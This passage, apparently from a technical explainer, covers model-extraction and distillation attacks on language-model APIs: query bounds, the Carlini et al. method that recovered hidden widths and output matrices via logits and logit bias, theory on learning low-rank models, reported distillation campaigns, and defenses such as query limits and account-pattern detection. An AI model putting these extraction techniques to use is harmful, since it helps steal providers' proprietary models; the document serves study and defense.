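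A simple procedure gives an upper limit on the number of queries needed. On the input (1, 0, …, 0), the logit of each token is the first entry of its row. The copier can submit this input many times, count how often each token appears, and take logarithms to get the first column of the matrix, up to a constant added to every entry. For a row of 4,096 entries to be within 0.025 of the truth overall, each entry must be accurate to about 0.00039. That takes about 6.6 million appearances of each token, or 660 billion queries if all the tokens are about equally likely. Doing the same for all 4,096 columns takes about 2.7 quadrillion queries, so the smallest number that works is between 25 million and 2.7 quadrillion.

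In *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, Hsu and Mazumdar (2023) studied how many samples it takes to recover the weights in the two-token case when the inputs are random. The answer depends on the number of weights, the permitted error, and the inverse temperature, which controls how noisy the sampled tokens are. They found that the number of samples follows a different rule in each of three temperature ranges.

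### When the API returns scores

Most of these queries are needed to average out sampling noise. If the box returned exact logits, a single query with the input (1, 0, …, 0) would give the first column, and 4,096 queries would give the whole matrix. Doubling the accuracy would no longer require four times as many queries, because only rounding would limit the precision. Log probabilities would work just as well, since they differ from the logits only by a shared shift, which the copier can't recover anyway.

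Someone copying a real language model can't set x directly but can still use linear algebra. Each prompt produces one list of logits, and in a model of width 2,048 every such list is a weighted sum of the output matrix's 2,048 columns. Once the copier has 2,048 independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. The number of independent lists therefore gives the width, and a standard matrix factorization gives the output matrix up to a change of coordinates. The copier can't determine that change, because a matching change in the earlier layers would cancel it.

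Carlini and colleagues used this method, with OpenAI's permission, on models available in January 2024. They found that ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage a width of 2,048, neither of which OpenAI had published. Recovering the output matrix took fewer than 20 million queries and about $4 for ada, and fewer than 40 million queries and about $12 for babbage. The method needed this many queries because the API showed scores for only a few tokens at a time. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering the matrices would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, which are not linear.

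A copier can sometimes avoid needing on the order of 1/ε² queries even when an API hides log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues also studied APIs that return only a token but let the user add a bias to chosen logits. If such an API always returns the token with the highest adjusted logit, there is no sampling noise, and each answer narrows the range in which a logit can lie. Their best method of this kind recovered logits to 18 bits of precision, about one part in 260,000, with fewer than four queries per logit. To estimate a token's probability that precisely from random samples, a copier would have to see the token about 70 billion times.

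Carlini and colleagues proposed defenses that include removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log probabilities. Access to both the bias setting and log probabilities made the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI and Google responded with similar defenses.

### Learning a whole model from queries

Theorists have also asked whether a copier could learn the behavior of an entire language model with a guarantee of accuracy. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume the copier can submit any opening text and receive a randomly sampled continuation. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats a similar kind of access as a natural description of what closed commercial models allow.

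Liu and Moitra also assume that the model has low rank. In a model of rank S, the continuation probabilities after any opening are a weighted sum of those after S particular openings. Hidden Markov models, an early type of language model in which each token depends on a hidden state with S possible values, have rank at most S.

The algorithm finds a suitable set of openings and estimates the probabilities after them by repeated sampling. It then generates text one token at a time, updating the weights after each token. Small errors could double at every step, so the algorithm replaces each estimated distribution with the closest one that the chosen openings can produce, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This makes the errors add up instead of multiplying.

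The number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and 1/η, where η is the permitted error. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy's distribution over whole texts is within a total variation distance of η from the original's. This theorem has no equivalent of the limit E because the copier may use any opening, although a finite vocabulary and a fixed text length leave only finitely many inputs. The theorem guarantees accuracy on texts that the model tends to write, so a copy that satisfies it can still be badly wrong after an opening that the model would almost never produce. The copy's internal numbers also need not resemble the original weights.

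The probabilities of real language models do not have low rank, because the likely continuations of different prompts hardly overlap. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, therefore assume that the logits have low rank instead. They tested this assumption on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations. The error of a rank-k approximation to the logits fell slowly as k increased, roughly as k^(−0.1).

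Their copier can submit any sequence of tokens and receives the log probability of every possible next token. The resulting copy is again close to the original in total variation. For texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of n tokens and a permitted error of η, the number of queries is of the order of

T¹³k⁴n⁴/η⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. For texts of only 20 tokens, T¹³ is already about 80 quadrillion. The theorem also requires an approximation error below about k^(−9.5), far smaller than the error measured on OLMo 2. It proves that the cost need not grow exponentially with the length of the text, but nobody could afford to run the algorithm at that cost.

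Most commercial APIs provide less access than this proof needs. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), production endpoints typically return log probabilities for only a few top tokens, such as 5 or 20. If an API returns only samples, the copier has to estimate the logits, and the 1/ε² cost returns with a large extra factor. Golowich and colleagues show that estimating all the logits for one prompt to within ε takes on the order of

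e^(2λ)·n/ε²

samples, where λ is the largest distance of any logit from the average. With λ = 10, n = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5 quadrillion samples for a single prompt.

The exponential factor arises because tokens with very low logits almost never appear. If two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 in one model, and 40 and 20 in another, both models nearly always output the first token. Large logits can therefore protect a model against this kind of copying, even though large inputs can make two models very easy to tell apart.

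A copier who can raise the temperature enough to bring every logit within 1 of the average avoids the exponential factor. This isn't possible with newer models that reject or ignore the temperature setting. Golowich and colleagues left open whether a copier with samples alone could avoid the factor in some other way. If the copier can't choose the prompts and sees only random texts from the model, learning even a model of logit rank 2 can be as hard as a problem that computer scientists widely believe to be intractable.

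### Copying behavior instead of weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The student can have a different architecture and different weights, so the minimum number of queries needed to recover the teacher's weights does not apply to distillation.

A similar minimum does apply to a very close copy. If a copy's output distribution is within a Hellinger distance of η from the original's on every allowed input, we can use the copy to tell which of two candidates is the original, provided the candidates are slightly more than 2η apart on some input. Making such a copy therefore takes at least about 0.015/η² queries, which is only 150 when η is 0.01. The number actually needed may be higher.

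Most distillers don't need such a close match. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity (agreeing with the original on all inputs) from accuracy (performing as well as the original on some set of tasks). A student can write good code without reproducing the teacher's probability for each next token. *Identified-Set Geometry* measures skill transfer separately from how closely the distributions match, because one can improve without the other.

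A high query count for telling A and B apart doesn't make either model harder to distill. If no prompt separates the two models by more than 0.01, even an ideal observer needs at least about 600 tokens to distinguish them. But a student trained on either one would learn nearly the same behavior, so the distiller doesn't need to know which model the provider was serving.

The kind of output matters more. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares learners who see a model's full reasoning with learners who see only its final answers. In one constructed family of problems, the first bits of each reasoning trace give strong evidence about the rules that generate it, while the final bit gives only weak evidence about one rule. With N groups of rules, traces of M steps and a permitted error of ε, a learner needs on the order of N samples if it sees full traces, but NM/ε if it sees only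 the answers. Ignoring constant factors, that means 100 samples versus 10 million when N = 100, M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The gap may be smaller for real reasoning, but the example explains why a distiller would want the reasoning and why a provider would hide it.

### What the laboratories have reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 more. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September news story, gives a larger figure for Alibaba, which may overlap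 with the earlier one.

| Company that Anthropic accused | Month of the accusation | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million |

Other organizations describe similar activity. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and tried to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The operators did this by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking into any database.

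Distillers can also switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These figures are counts of exchanges, reported by companies and agencies that want to stop distillation. They do not measure how much any student model gained from the data, or how many exchanges would have been enough.

### What a query limit can guarantee

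A query limit can keep a change of model secret. If no allowed prompt separates the old and new versions by a Hellinger distance of more than 0.001 at any token of a reply, observers who see fewer than about 60,000 tokens in total can't reliably tell which version is running. The limit has to apply to all customers together, because they can pool what they see.

The theorem is much less useful for protecting weights. For a model of width 4,096, whose inputs to the output layer have length 64, the general minimum for recovering the rows is only about 2,900 queries at an accuracy of 0.0001, and less than one query at an accuracy of 0.01. Real recovery from samples almost certainly takes far more queries, but the theorem does not prove this. A copier who exceeds the minimum has not necessarily succeeded. If the API returns log probabilities, a limit based on sampling noise no longer protects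 the output matrix.

For distillation, the theorem gives no safe number of queries. A limit on each account would also do little against the campaigns in the table. If people linked to Alibaba spread 28.8 million exchanges evenly over 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5, each account made about 26 a day, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed. Carlini and colleagues raised the related objection that, to stop one person from using many accounts to get around a limit on bias queries, a provider would have to track queries across all users, which could threaten their privacy.

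Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, and groups of accounts that shared payment methods and timing. Distillers respond by hiding their requests in other traffic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

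Another defense is to make the outputs less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A 99 percent cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, ten times the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.
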